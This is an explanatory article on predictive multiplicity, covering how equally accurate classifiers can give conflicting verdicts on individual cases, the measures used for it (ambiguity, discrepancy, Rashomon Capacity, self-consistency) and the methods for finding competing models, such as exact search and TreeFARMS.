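# Predictive Multiplicity: When Equally Accurate Models Disagree on Individual Cases

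## What does it mean for equally accurate models to disagree?

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models perform almost equally well on a prediction problem but give conflicting predictions for some individual cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) introduced the term, though statisticians had known for decades that many different models can fit the same data. It matters most when models are used to make decisions about people. For example, a bank may have two equally accurate models of who repays a loan, and one may accept an applicant whom the other rejects.

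### Classifiers, labels and error

A classifier is a procedure that takes the features of a case, such as age or income, and returns one category from a fixed list. The categories might be repay or default, ill or healthy, or patient A or patient B. The category returned is the model's prediction, or verdict.

Developers rarely write such a procedure by hand. They start from training data, a collection of past cases. Each case has features and a label, the answer that counts as correct. Developers also choose a class of models, the family of procedures the computer may search. The class might be all decision trees with at most four yes-or-no questions, all weighted sums of the features with a cut-off, or all settings of the numerical weights in a neural network of a given size. Training searches that class for a model whose predictions match the labels well. The error rate is the share of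 cases on which prediction and label differ, and accuracy is the share on which they match.

A model can do well on its training data by memorizing it, so developers hold back some labeled cases as a test set. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) describes an early example in *Statistical Modeling*. His team tried to forecast the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. They fitted equations to five years of records and tested them on the next two, where the equations raised too many false alarms to be useful.

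Error on a test set is only an estimate, because nobody has labels for every case a model may encounter, so tiny differences in test error mean little. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) treats two models as equally accurate when the difference between their accuracies is too small to matter for any practical purpose, as with 97.8989% and 97.8990%. The near-optimal set contains every model in a class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in this set give different predictions for the same case.

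### Two rules for one kidney

Suppose, for example, that a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who could receive it, and it wants a rule that chooses as a panel of people would. It has ten past pairs of patients, each labeled with the panel's choice. One candidate rule gives the kidney to the younger patient, and another gives it to the patient who drinks less alcohol.

| Pairs | The younger patient drinks | The panel chose | Age rule | Drinking rule |
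|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | less | the younger | right | right |
| 7 and 8 | more | the older | wrong | right |
| 9 and 10 | more | the younger | right | wrong |

Each rule is right on eight of the ten pairs, an error rate of 20%, yet the rules choose different patients in four pairs. Because there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one model matches the label whenever two models conflict. Two models with the same number of errors must therefore each be right in half of their conflicts. The error rate counts the mistakes but does not record which patients they affect.

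An eleventh pair consists of a 35-year-old who has two drinks a day and a 60-year-old who does not drink. The age rule picks the 35-year-old and the drinking rule picks the 60-year-old. In the four earlier pairs where the rules disagreed, the panel agreed with each rule twice, so the record provides no reason to trust one rule over the other here.

Both rules may be crude, but a richer class of models might not settle the eleventh pair. It could well contain a rule that matches all ten earlier pairs, for instance by weighing years of age against drinks per day. However, it would probably contain many such rules, each weighing the two differently, and these could conflict over the eleventh.

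### Breiman and the Rashomon effect

Breiman worked as a consultant for thirteen years before joining the statistics department at Berkeley. In a 2001 paper, he criticized statisticians for relying too heavily on "data models". He estimated that 98% of them assumed an equation for how nature produced the data, fitted it, and drew conclusions about nature from the fitted numbers. He wanted more of them to treat nature's workings as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts.

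One of Breiman's arguments was that many good models can exist for the same data. Suppose two statisticians fit different models to the same data, and both models pass the standard checks. The models describe nature's mechanism differently and lead to different conclusions, and the checks cannot show which description is true. Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", meaning that many different equations within one class have about the same minimum error. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people witness an incident that leaves one person dead. In court they report the same facts but tell very different stories.

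His main example is a search for the best equation that uses five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three examples. Only the eighth variable appears in more than one of them, and its weight is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. Which variables seem to matter therefore depends on which equation is chosen. He found the same problem with more flexible models. Removing a random 2 or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Training one small neural network 100 times from random starting weights produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

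Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts this argument against data models but rejects Breiman's belief that accurate models generally have to be complicated. She argues from the same effect that when a great many good models exist, some are likely to be simple, even small enough to fit on an index card. She limits this claim to noisy problems, in which the features do not fully determine the label.

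### From conflicting explanations to conflicting verdicts

Breiman's examples are about explanations, and rival models with different explanations may still treat every case the same way. If the younger patient in all ten kidney pairs also had more dependent children, a rule that picks the patient with more dependents would agree with the age rule on every pair, but for a different reason. Black and colleagues cite an example from earlier research in which two credit-scoring models make exactly the same predictions, but the explanation for one rests on gender and the explanation for the other on income and tax payments. A rejected applicant would have good reason to care which model the bank used, even though both would reject them.

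Black and colleagues call differences in how equally accurate models reach their predictions "procedural multiplicity". Predictive multiplicity always involves procedural multiplicity, because models must process a case differently to give it opposite predictions. But models can process a case differently and still give it the same prediction.

However, models that give "the same verdict" are only known to agree on the cases someone has checked. The age rule and the dependents rule would disagree about an older patient with more children. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, describes how he and 39 colleagues looked for such cases in large neural networks. They trained several copies of a system, usually varying only the random starting weights, and confirmed that the copies did about equally well on the test set. Then they altered the inputs, for example by pixelating photographs or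 switching the type of camera used for a medical image. The copies now differed far more in performance than they had on the test set, sometimes by an order of magnitude.

Marx and colleagues extended the study of disagreement between models from their explanations to their predictions. They point out that many models are now built only to predict, so nobody may ever consult their explanations, and that in lending and criminal justice the predictions affect people. If one model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and an equally accurate one predicts the opposite, the prediction for that defendant depends on which model is chosen. Marx and colleagues proposed two measures of how much predictions depend on this choice, ambiguity and discrepancy, and found substantial conflict between models' predictions in data on reoffending.

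Researchers increasingly divide multiplicity into several forms, which can differ in size. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers and lists conflicting predictions and conflicting explanations as separate forms, alongside several rarer ones. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) support the separation with experiments in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks in the near-optimal set than varying the order of the training data did, yet those fewer networks conflicted more in their predictions. The number of good models is therefore poor evidence of how much their predictions conflict.

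### Surrogates and fidelity

People usually cannot work out why a neural network made a particular prediction by reading its millions of numerical weights. One response is to build a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that imitates the network.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, described an influential method in the mid-1990s for approximating a neural network with a decision tree. Their program, Trepan, replaces the training cases' original labels with the network's predictions, then grows a tree that reproduces those predictions. Where a branch has too few real cases to choose a good split, Trepan generates artificial ones and uses the network to label them too. In their experiments, each tree could have at most 15 branching points.

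Accuracy was the share of test cases on which the tree matched the true label, and fidelity was the share on which it matched the network. On a set of 303 heart patients, the network was 84.5% accurate, the trees were 81.8% accurate, and fidelity was 94.1%. The tree and network therefore disagreed on 5.9% of patients. If the diagnosis is yes or no, these figures imply that the network was right and the tree wrong on about 4.3% of patients, and the tree was right and the network wrong on about 1.6%. The tree's correct answers on that 1.6% raise its accuracy but lower its fidelity.

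Building a surrogate is also a prediction problem, but the targets are the network's outputs instead of labels. What holds for equally accurate models can therefore also hold for equally faithful surrogates. For example, two of them can give opposite predictions for the same patient.

### Moral classifiers and hard cases

The kidney panel's label records a judgment, whereas the label in the heart data records a fact about the patient. A moral classifier is a model trained, usually on human judgments like the panel's, to output a moral verdict on a described case. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers have built them for food donation, kidney exchange and the dilemmas of self-driving cars. The standard method is to present people with many hypothetical choices and fit a model to their answers, on the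 assumption that the answers reflect stable preferences.

Keswani and colleagues tested that assumption by interviewing 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Participants weighted the same features differently, and half used thresholds or other non-linear rules, which a simple weighted sum cannot reproduce. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. A model could match such a person's choices without matching how the person reached them.

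People also disagree with one another. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used 14 pairs of patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. Across easy and difficult pairs, about 17% of the human responses went against the majority's choice. Below, a "hard case" means a moral case on which informed people disagree about the verdict. The word "informed" is needed because some disagreement comes only from missing information. Participants in the interviews noted that further facts about a patient might change their decision. A split among survey respondents therefore suggests a hard case but does not establish one.

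### Three standards for a verdict

Calling a moral classifier's verdict correct can mean that it matches the human label, the network's output, or what is morally right.

A model's accuracy is how often its predictions match the labels. When the labels are moral judgments, accuracy measures agreement with the people who supplied them, often with the majority of those people. A model that sided with the majority on all 14 of Dickerson and colleagues' pairs would make no errors against the majority labels, but it would still disagree with roughly one in six human responses.

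Comparing a surrogate with the network measures its fidelity, a term that is easily misunderstood. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, observes that everyone wants explanations to be faithful, but few people specify whether they mean faithful to the model or to the real-world process that produced the data. His example is a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low risk because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. A surrogate containing the rule "asthma lowers the risk" would be faithful to that network but would badly mislead a doctor about asthma.

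No dataset records what is morally right. Suppose the panel prefers a patient who doesn't drink, while the network and a surrogate both pick a younger patient who does. The surrogate's choice is faithful because it matches the network's, but it counts as an error because it differs from the panel's, which is the label. Whether it is also morally wrong depends on whether past drinking should count against a patient, and neither comparison addresses that question. This distinction requires only that a panel can be mistaken, not a particular theory of moral truth. People who change their minds about who should get a kidney seem to admit that they can be mistaken too.

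The three standards also differ in when people can apply them. The eleventh pair of patients has no label, and if it is a hard case, informed people will disagree about the right choice. The network's output is available for any case by running the network. Fidelity is therefore the easiest of the three to measure, but a surrogate with high fidelity may still be wrong about the panel's judgment or about whom the hospital ought to choose.

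## How is the disagreement measured?

One number is enough to describe how much two models disagree. The two kidney rules, for example, conflict on four of the ten past pairs. A near-optimal set may contain thousands of models, or infinitely many, so its disagreement can be measured in several ways. One measure is the number of patients who would get a different verdict from at least one good model. Another is the number who would get a different verdict if the hospital switched to one particular good model. A third is how often two good models picked at random agree. These measures can give very different results for the same set.

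### The near-optimal set, ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues begin with $n$ past cases. Case $i$ has features $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, so the error rate of a model $h$ is

$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{\text{number of cases where } h(x_i) \neq y_i}{n}$$

They then take a baseline model $h_0$, the one a developer would deploy, and an error tolerance $\epsilon$. With $\mathcal{H}$ for the class of models, the near-optimal set around the baseline is

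$$S_\epsilon(h_0) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{R}(h) \leq \hat{R}(h_0) + \epsilon\}$$

If the baseline is wrong on 20% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong on at most 21%, including models no one has trained.

To count conflicts, let $c_i(h) = \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$, which equals 1 if model $h$ and the baseline $h_0$ predict different outcomes for case $i$ and 0 otherwise.

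Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one model in the set reverses the baseline's verdict:

$$\alpha_\epsilon(h_0) = \frac{\max_{h \in S_\epsilon(h_0)} c_1(h) + \dots + \max_{h \in S_\epsilon(h_0)} c_n(h)}{n}$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of the baseline's verdicts that any single model in the set reverses:

$$\delta_\epsilon(h_0) = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon(h_0)} \frac{c_1(h) + \dots + c_n(h)}{n}$$

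The two formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. Ambiguity is the share of verdicts that at least one model reverses, and it can be a different model for each verdict. Discrepancy is the largest share of verdicts that any single model reverses. Discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity, because every verdict that a single model reverses also counts toward ambiguity.

Marx and colleagues intend ambiguity to show what share of people have grounds to contest a prediction because it depends on the choice of model. They intend discrepancy to show the largest share of predictions that could change if a bank or court replaced its model with a competing one.

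### An example with 100 cases

Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 cases that have two yes-or-no features. The label is positive when exactly one of the features is present. The models are linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and predict a positive label if the sum reaches a cut-off.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Cases | Label | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
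|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 25 | − | − | − | − | + (wrong) |
| no | yes | 25 | + | + | + | − (wrong) | + |
| yes | no | 25 | + | + | − (wrong) | + | + |
| yes | yes | 25 | − | + (wrong) | − | − | − |

No linear classifier can get all four groups right. The first row requires a cut-off above zero, and the middle rows require each feature's weight to reach that cut-off alone. But then the two weights together also reach it, so the classifier wrongly labels the last row positive. The best linear classifiers get one group wrong, for an accuracy of 75%. There are four ways to do that, one for each model in the table.

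With model A as the baseline and a tolerance of zero, model B reverses A's verdicts in the last two rows, model C in the second and fourth, and model D in the first and fourth. Each model reverses 50 verdicts, so discrepancy is 50%. At least one of them reverses each of the 100 verdicts, so ambiguity is 100%. Both figures are the same whichever of the four models is the baseline. All 100 verdicts depend on the choice of model, even though no linear classifier is more accurate than these four.

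### A ceiling on discrepancy

An accurate baseline leaves little room for conflict. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error plus the tolerance:

$$\delta_\epsilon(h_0) \leq 2\hat{R}(h_0) + \epsilon$$

One proof of the bound on discrepancy treats each model's list of predictions as a point in space and uses the triangle inequality, but counting cases gives the same result. When the baseline and a competing model make different predictions for a case, at least one of them is wrong, because the case has only one label. The share of cases where they conflict therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, $\hat{R}(h_0) + \hat{R}(h)$. The competing model is in the near-optimal set, so its error rate is at most $\hat{R}(h_0) + \epsilon$, and the sum is at most $2\hat{R}(h_0) + \epsilon$. This limit holds for every model in the set, including the one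 with the most conflicts, whose share of conflicts is the discrepancy.

In the 100-case example the ceiling is 2 × 25% + 0 = 50%, which is exactly the discrepancy. The two kidney rules reach the ceiling as well, since each errs on 20% of the pairs and they conflict on 40%. In both examples the models never err on the same case. When only two verdicts are possible, models that are both wrong about a case agree about it, so shared errors produce no conflict. The exact share of conflicts is

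$$\hat{R}(h_0) + \hat{R}(h) - 2 \times (\text{share of cases that both get wrong})$$

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to software updates, where a company replaces a model that is 90% accurate with one that is 91% accurate. The share of predictions that change can range from 1%, if the new model keeps all the old one's correct answers, to 19%, if the two have no errors in common.

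Real models usually share many errors, so the ceiling can be far above the true figure. Marx and colleagues measured discrepancy on records of defendants whom US courts had scored with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Their baseline erred on 32.7% of the training cases, so the ceiling was 66.4% at a tolerance of one percentage point. The actual discrepancy was about 17%. Given their error rates, the two models must have both misclassified the same quarter of the defendants.

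Ambiguity has no comparable upper limit, because each additional model can err on different cases. In the 100-case example, ambiguity reaches 100% even though no model errs on more than 25% of cases.

### Choosing the tolerance

The 100-case example has plenty of conflict at a tolerance of zero. But a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better once deployed, so Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance $\epsilon$ large enough that the near-optimal set probably includes the model that will perform best in deployment. In practice, researchers often use a round number such as 1%.

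A better tolerance would depend on how much data there is. In *Rashomon Capacity*, Hsu and Calmon (2022) suggest setting the maximum loss at the upper end of a confidence interval around the best model's measured loss. The interval's width usually shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so four times as many cases would halve the tolerance.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, tried a rule of this kind on medical images. They trained 50 networks for each combination of dataset and network design, computed a confidence interval for the error of the most accurate one, and kept every network whose own interval overlapped it. For one design, the best network was wrong on 9.1% of 1,000 retinal test scans and the cut-off was 13.1%, a tolerance of about 4 points. On breast ultrasound, with only 156 test images, the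 best network of the same design was wrong on 9.6% and the cut-off was 21.8%, a tolerance of about 12 points. A fixed tolerance of one point would have excluded many networks without good evidence that they were worse than the best one.

However, overlapping intervals are a lenient standard because, as Lockfisch and colleagues point out, two intervals can overlap even when the models really differ. They also used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same images, so a test set that is easy for both doesn't distort the comparison. For one design on abdominal scans, 48 of the 50 networks passed the interval rule. Under McNemar's test on the test images, only about 12% of the other networks showed no significant difference from the best one. So two reasonable statistical rules can produce very different near-optimal sets from the same networks.

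Marx and colleagues avoid choosing a single tolerance by plotting ambiguity and discrepancy for every tolerance, which also shows whether a small change in $\epsilon$ makes a big difference. Papers define $\epsilon$ differently, which matters when comparing their figures. For Marx and colleagues, it is the margin above the baseline's error. For Hsu and Calmon, it is the highest loss a model may have, and for Lockfisch and colleagues, it is the highest error. In the retina example, their $\epsilon$ of 13.1% corresponds to a tolerance of 4 points.

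### The model class, the baseline and the cases

The conflict in the 100-case example exists only because the models have to be linear. A decision tree could split on the first feature and then the second, and match every label. The best error in the class of such trees is zero, so at a tolerance of zero the upper bound on discrepancy is zero too, and the conflict disappears. But a richer class can also increase conflict. If the best error stays the same, enlarging the class can only add models to the near-optimal set, which can raise ambiguity and discrepancy but never lower them.

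Researchers who look at only some of the models in a class tend to underestimate how much the models disagree. Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 linear models on the COMPAS data by varying the settings of a standard method, and found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. An exact search over all linear classifiers within one point of the best gave an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. They conclude that a quick search can detect predictive multiplicity but cannot rule it out.

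The baseline's error sets the cut-off for including other models in the set, so a poor baseline lets in more models and allows more conflicting predictions. Marx and colleagues use the most accurate model in the class as the baseline so that a bad choice of baseline can't explain the conflict.

Ambiguity is the same whichever model in a fixed set is the baseline. If two models conflict on a case, the baseline can't match both, so at least one of them reverses its prediction. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* accordingly includes a version of ambiguity without a baseline, the share of cases on which at least two good models conflict. Discrepancy does depend on the baseline. If only two predictions are possible for each case, and one competitor reverses five of the baseline's predictions while another reverses five different ones, the two competitors conflict with each other on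 ten cases.

Marx and colleagues count conflicts on the training data. This is reasonable for their linear models, which have too few weights to memorize thousands of cases. On the COMPAS data, the competing model that conflicted most with the baseline did so on 16.8% of training cases and 15.1% of test cases. Counting on the training data would work badly for large neural networks, which can often match almost every training label. The ceiling on training discrepancy would then be about $\epsilon$, however much the networks conflicted on new cases. *Predictive Churn* counts conflicts on held-out cases instead. Labels are needed only to decide which models are good enough. Anyone can then check whether those models conflict on an unlabeled case, such as the eleventh kidney pair.

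### Conflicting risk estimates

Many models compute a score before they return a decision. A bank's model might estimate a 40% risk of default and then apply a cut-off of 50%. Two such models can return the same decision from very different scores, and the measures above do not capture that difference.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) gives an example with 400 artificial cases. Two models perform almost equally well and give the same yes-or-no prediction for every case, yet for one case the first estimates a risk of 9.3% and the second 40.0%. A doctor might well treat a patient with a 40% risk of serious illness differently from one with a 9% risk.

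They therefore adapt the definitions to scores. Write $g(x_i)$ for the risk that a model $g$ estimates for case $i$, and $g_0$ for the baseline. The viable prediction range of a case runs from the lowest to the highest estimate that any near-optimal model gives it:

$$V_\epsilon(x_i) = \left[\min_{g \in S_\epsilon(g_0)} g(x_i),\ \max_{g \in S_\epsilon(g_0)} g(x_i)\right]$$

To count conflicts, the user also picks a threshold $t$, the smallest gap between two estimates that matters in practice. This might be 5 percentage points in one application and 30 in another. Ambiguity becomes the share of cases for which some near-optimal model's estimate is at least $t$ away from the baseline's:

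$$A_{t,\epsilon}(g_0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_{g \in S_\epsilon(g_0)} |g(x_i) - g_0(x_i)| \geq t\right]$$

Discrepancy is again the largest share that a single model can account for:

$$D_{t,\epsilon}(g_0) = \max_{g \in S_\epsilon(g_0)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[|g(x_i) - g_0(x_i)| \geq t\right]$$

The definitions also let users judge performance by measures other than the error rate, such as how well the estimated risks match observed frequencies. In a hospital, ambiguity would be the share of patients who received no estimate if the hospital withheld it whenever at least one good model conflicted with the baseline.

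### Rashomon Capacity

Counting verdicts can also exaggerate disagreement. Scores of 49% and 51% are nearly the same, but a 50% cut-off turns them into opposite verdicts. Hsu and Calmon designed Rashomon Capacity to measure how much the models' scores for a single case vary, without using a cut-off. It also works for more than two categories, where a model's score is a list of probabilities that add up to 1.

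The calculation starts with the scores that all near-optimal models give the case. Each model gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The next step is to find the central score $q$ that is closest to the models' scores on average. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, written $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weights are then adjusted to make this average divergence as large as possible. The result is $C$, and Rashomon Capacity is 2 to the power of $C$:

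$$m_C(x_i) = 2^{C(x_i)}, \qquad C(x_i) = \sup_{P}\ \inf_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\, D_{KL}(h(x_i)\,\|\,q)$$

Here $P$ stands for the weights, and "sup" and "inf" mean the largest and smallest attainable values. The name comes from information theory, where $C$ is the capacity of a noisy communication channel.

Capacity runs from 1 to the number of categories. It is 1 only if all the models give the case the same score, and it reaches the maximum only if, for every category, some model is certain that the case belongs there. Adding models to the set never lowers capacity. Hsu and Calmon argue that any good measure of predictive multiplicity should have these properties. They also prove that, for any one case, some group of models no larger than the number of categories has the same capacity as the whole near-optimal set, even if that set is infinite.

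Two models with scores of 49% and 51% have a capacity of about 1.0002. If capacity is calculated from their verdicts instead, it is 2, the maximum for two categories. But capacity can make even a large difference in scores look minor. For the case with estimates of 9.3% and 40.0%, it is only about 1.07. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge this and recommend reporting conflict in both scores and verdicts.

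### Pairwise disagreement and self-consistency

All the measures so far depend on the most extreme models. If 999 models accept an applicant and one rejects her, the case counts toward ambiguity just as much as if 500 accepted her and 500 rejected her. Pairwise disagreement separates the two situations. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, define it, following earlier work, as the share of all pairs of models that conflict on the case. If $B_1$ of $B$ models give a positive verdict and $B_0$ a negative one, it is

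$$\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Self-consistency is the probability that two different models drawn at random from a collection agree on a given case. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* with an experiment on the COMPAS data. They trained 100 models by the same method, each on a different random sample of the training cases. All 100 made the same prediction for one defendant, giving a self-consistency of 1, but they split evenly on another, giving a value just under 0.5.

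With two possible verdicts, the lowest self-consistency can go is about 0.5, so middling values indicate more disagreement than they might suggest. A value of 0.7 corresponds to a split of roughly 82 to 18, and if one model in 100 disagrees with the rest, the value is 0.98. The lowest possible value drops with more categories, so Lockfisch and colleagues rescale their version to run from 0 to 1 for any number of models and categories.

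Cooper and colleagues draw their models from a training process and not from a near-optimal set, so there is no baseline or tolerance. A model counts only if the process would produce it, regardless of its accuracy. Later researchers have applied self-consistency to other collections of models. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, use it for any finite set of models, and *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) describes it as average agreement among equivalent models. A self-consistency figure therefore means little without a statement of which models it covers. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since models that all make the same mistake are perfectly self-consistent.

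The older terms have also changed meaning. Banerjee and colleagues use "discrepancy" for the share of models that conflict with a reference model on one case, which is an average and not a maximum. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), "ambiguity" is the average width of the range of scores, so an ambiguity of 20% doesn't mean that 20% of people could get a different verdict. The same paper uses "discrepancy" for the largest average gap in score between any two models.

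### When the worst case and the average point in opposite directions

Suppose there are two collections of 101 models, and every model classifies the same 100 cases. In the first collection, one model is the baseline, and each of the other 100 differs from it on one case, a different case for each model. In the second, all the models agree on 80 cases, but they split into the same two groups, of 51 and 50, with opposite predictions on each of the other 20.

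| Collection | Ambiguity | Discrepancy | Average self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered dissenters | 100% | 1% | 98% |
| Two camps | 20% | 20% | 90% |

The scattered collection has five times the ambiguity of the two camps, but the two camps are much worse on both of the other measures. All the figures are correct. In the scattered collection, only one model in 101 would reverse any given verdict. In the other collection, all the models agree on most verdicts and split almost evenly on the remaining 20.

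Real models show similar gaps. Singh and Castillo studied 78 models that predict whether prisoners released in Catalonia will return to prison. Two randomly chosen models agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, yet for about 30% of people at least one of the 78 models gave a different prediction from the rest. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) applies the measures to forecasting models and counts two forecasts as conflicting when they differ by a lot relative to the best model's typical error. On most of its datasets, at least one pair of good models conflicted for almost every forecast, but a single pair conflicted on only about half of them.

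Ambiguity tends to rise as researchers train more models, while the self-consistency they should expect to measure stays the same. Suppose that 1% of the models a training process produces would reverse a certain verdict. A sample of 10 models has about a 10% chance of including one of them, and a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance. However, a developer can change self-consistency by changing how often the process produces each kind of model, which doesn't affect ambiguity over the full near-optimal set because that depends only on which models the set contains.

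The more useful measure depends on the decision. Ambiguity matters more to a prisoner who wants to challenge a prediction, because he needs only one equally good model that contradicts it. A prison service that wants to know how many predictions would change if it retrained its model from scratch would learn more from average self-consistency.

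## How are the competing models found?

Ambiguity and discrepancy depend on every model in the near-optimal set, but ordinary training produces only one. Singh and Castillo group the methods for finding the other models into listing the whole set, sampling from it, and searching it for a model with a particular property. The choice of method depends largely on the class of models. Researchers can search all linear classifiers and list all good small decision trees, but for neural networks they mostly have to sample.

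### Exact search for linear models

Nobody can list all the near-optimal linear classifiers, because their weights can take infinitely many values. But discrepancy depends on only one of them, the model that agrees least with the baseline. Marx and colleagues find it by solving

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) = h_0(x_i)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{R}(h) \leq \hat{R}(h_0) + \epsilon$$

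Training methods usually adjust the weights in small steps and follow the direction that improves the result. That doesn't work here, because a small step usually changes no verdicts at all. Marx and colleagues instead write the problem as a mixed integer program, in which some unknowns can take any value and others must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the new model's weights $w_j$ and one switch $a_i$ per person, which is 1 if the new model agrees with the baseline about that person and 0 if it doesn't. With verdicts written as +1 and −1, the following constraint ties the switches to the weights:

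$$M a_i \geq \gamma + h_0(x_i)\sum_j w_j x_{ij}$$

The sum is the new model's score for person $i$, and its sign is the model's prediction. $\gamma$ is a tiny positive number, and $M$ is large enough for the inequality to hold whenever $a_i$ is 1. If the score has the same sign as the baseline's prediction, the right-hand side is positive and $a_i$ must be 1. If the signs differ, the right-hand side is negative unless the score is almost exactly zero, so $a_i$ can be 0. The program minimizes the sum of the $a_i$, so it sets each one to 0 whenever it can.

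Another constraint keeps the new model in the near-optimal set by allowing it at most $\epsilon n$ more errors than the baseline. The new model can reverse many of the baseline's predictions and still meet this limit, because each incorrect prediction it reverses offsets a correct one it reverses. On the COMPAS data, the model that agreed least with the baseline reversed 16.8% of the training predictions, but its error rate was only 0.9 percentage points higher. It must therefore have turned about 8.9% of the predictions from right to wrong and 7.9% from wrong to right.

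Ambiguity requires a separate program for each person. The program for person $i$ finds $g_i$, the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the baseline's verdict on that person:

$$g_i \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \hat{R}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)$$

A near-optimal model reverses the verdict if and only if the error of $g_i$ is within the tolerance, because no model that reverses it has a lower error than $g_i$. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom the error of $g_i$ is within the tolerance. Changing $\epsilon$ changes only the cut-off, so the programs have to run only once to give the ambiguity at every tolerance. In one case, the baseline predicted that a defendant would be rearrested, and the program found a model that predicted the opposite. The two models had the same error rates, to one decimal place, on both the training and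 the test cases.

Standard software solves these programs using branch and bound, which divides the possible models into groups, calculates a limit on how good any model in a group could be, and discards the groups that cannot beat the best model found so far. When no remaining group could contain a better model, the software has proved that its answer is optimal. This can take a long time, and Marx and colleagues allowed up to six hours per dataset for discrepancy and another six for ambiguity. If time runs out, the best model found and the limit on the remaining groups still give a range that contains the true value.

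### Listing every good decision tree

There are finitely many decision trees if the features are yes-or-no and the depth is limited, but far too many to check one by one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees for 20 features and at most four questions on any path.

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first method that lists all the near-optimal sparse decision trees. Each tree's score is its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf (an end point of the tree, where it makes a prediction), and lower is better. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf improves the score only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. A tree counts as near-optimal if its score is within a chosen percentage of the best one.

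Suppose there are 100 cases, and the best tree has 3 leaves and makes 20 errors. Its score is 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23, so a tolerance of 10% puts the cut-off at 0.253. TreeFARMS finds this best score and then builds trees piece by piece. Suppose a half-built tree also has 3 leaves, and one of them, which is final, gets 23 cases wrong. TreeFARMS may still split the other two leaves, but even if those parts made no errors, the score would be at least 0.23 + 0.03 = 0.26. This is above the cut-off, so TreeFARMS can discard the half-built tree and every tree that extends it without examining them.

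TreeFARMS can discard even more trees by accounting for unavoidable errors. If two people have identical features but different labels, every tree is wrong about one of them. The list is still complete, because it discards only trees that provably miss the cut-off. With a low leaf penalty and a tolerance of 15%, the COMPAS data have about 10¹² near-optimal trees, too many to fit in memory. When the list is this large, users can draw trees at random from a compressed record of it.

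Xin and colleagues compared TreeFARMS with common ways of producing many different trees, such as training each one on a different part of the data. On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees with probability proportional to their plausibility found 488 distinct trees, and other methods found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these alternatives weren't near-optimal.

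Exact listing becomes slow when there are many features. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) developed a second exact method in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, but in tests by Heile and colleagues it took more than 34 hours on a dataset with 472 features. Heile and colleagues' own program, PRAXIS, took 35 seconds. For each question that could come next in a tree, PRAXIS divides the cases by their answers, quickly builds a reasonably good tree for each group, and adds the two scores. If the total is over the cut-off, it drops the question. Otherwise, it searches each group for all the trees that keep the total within the cut-off when combined with the quick tree for the other group. If it finds a better tree for one group, more trees may qualify for the other, so it searches the other group again.

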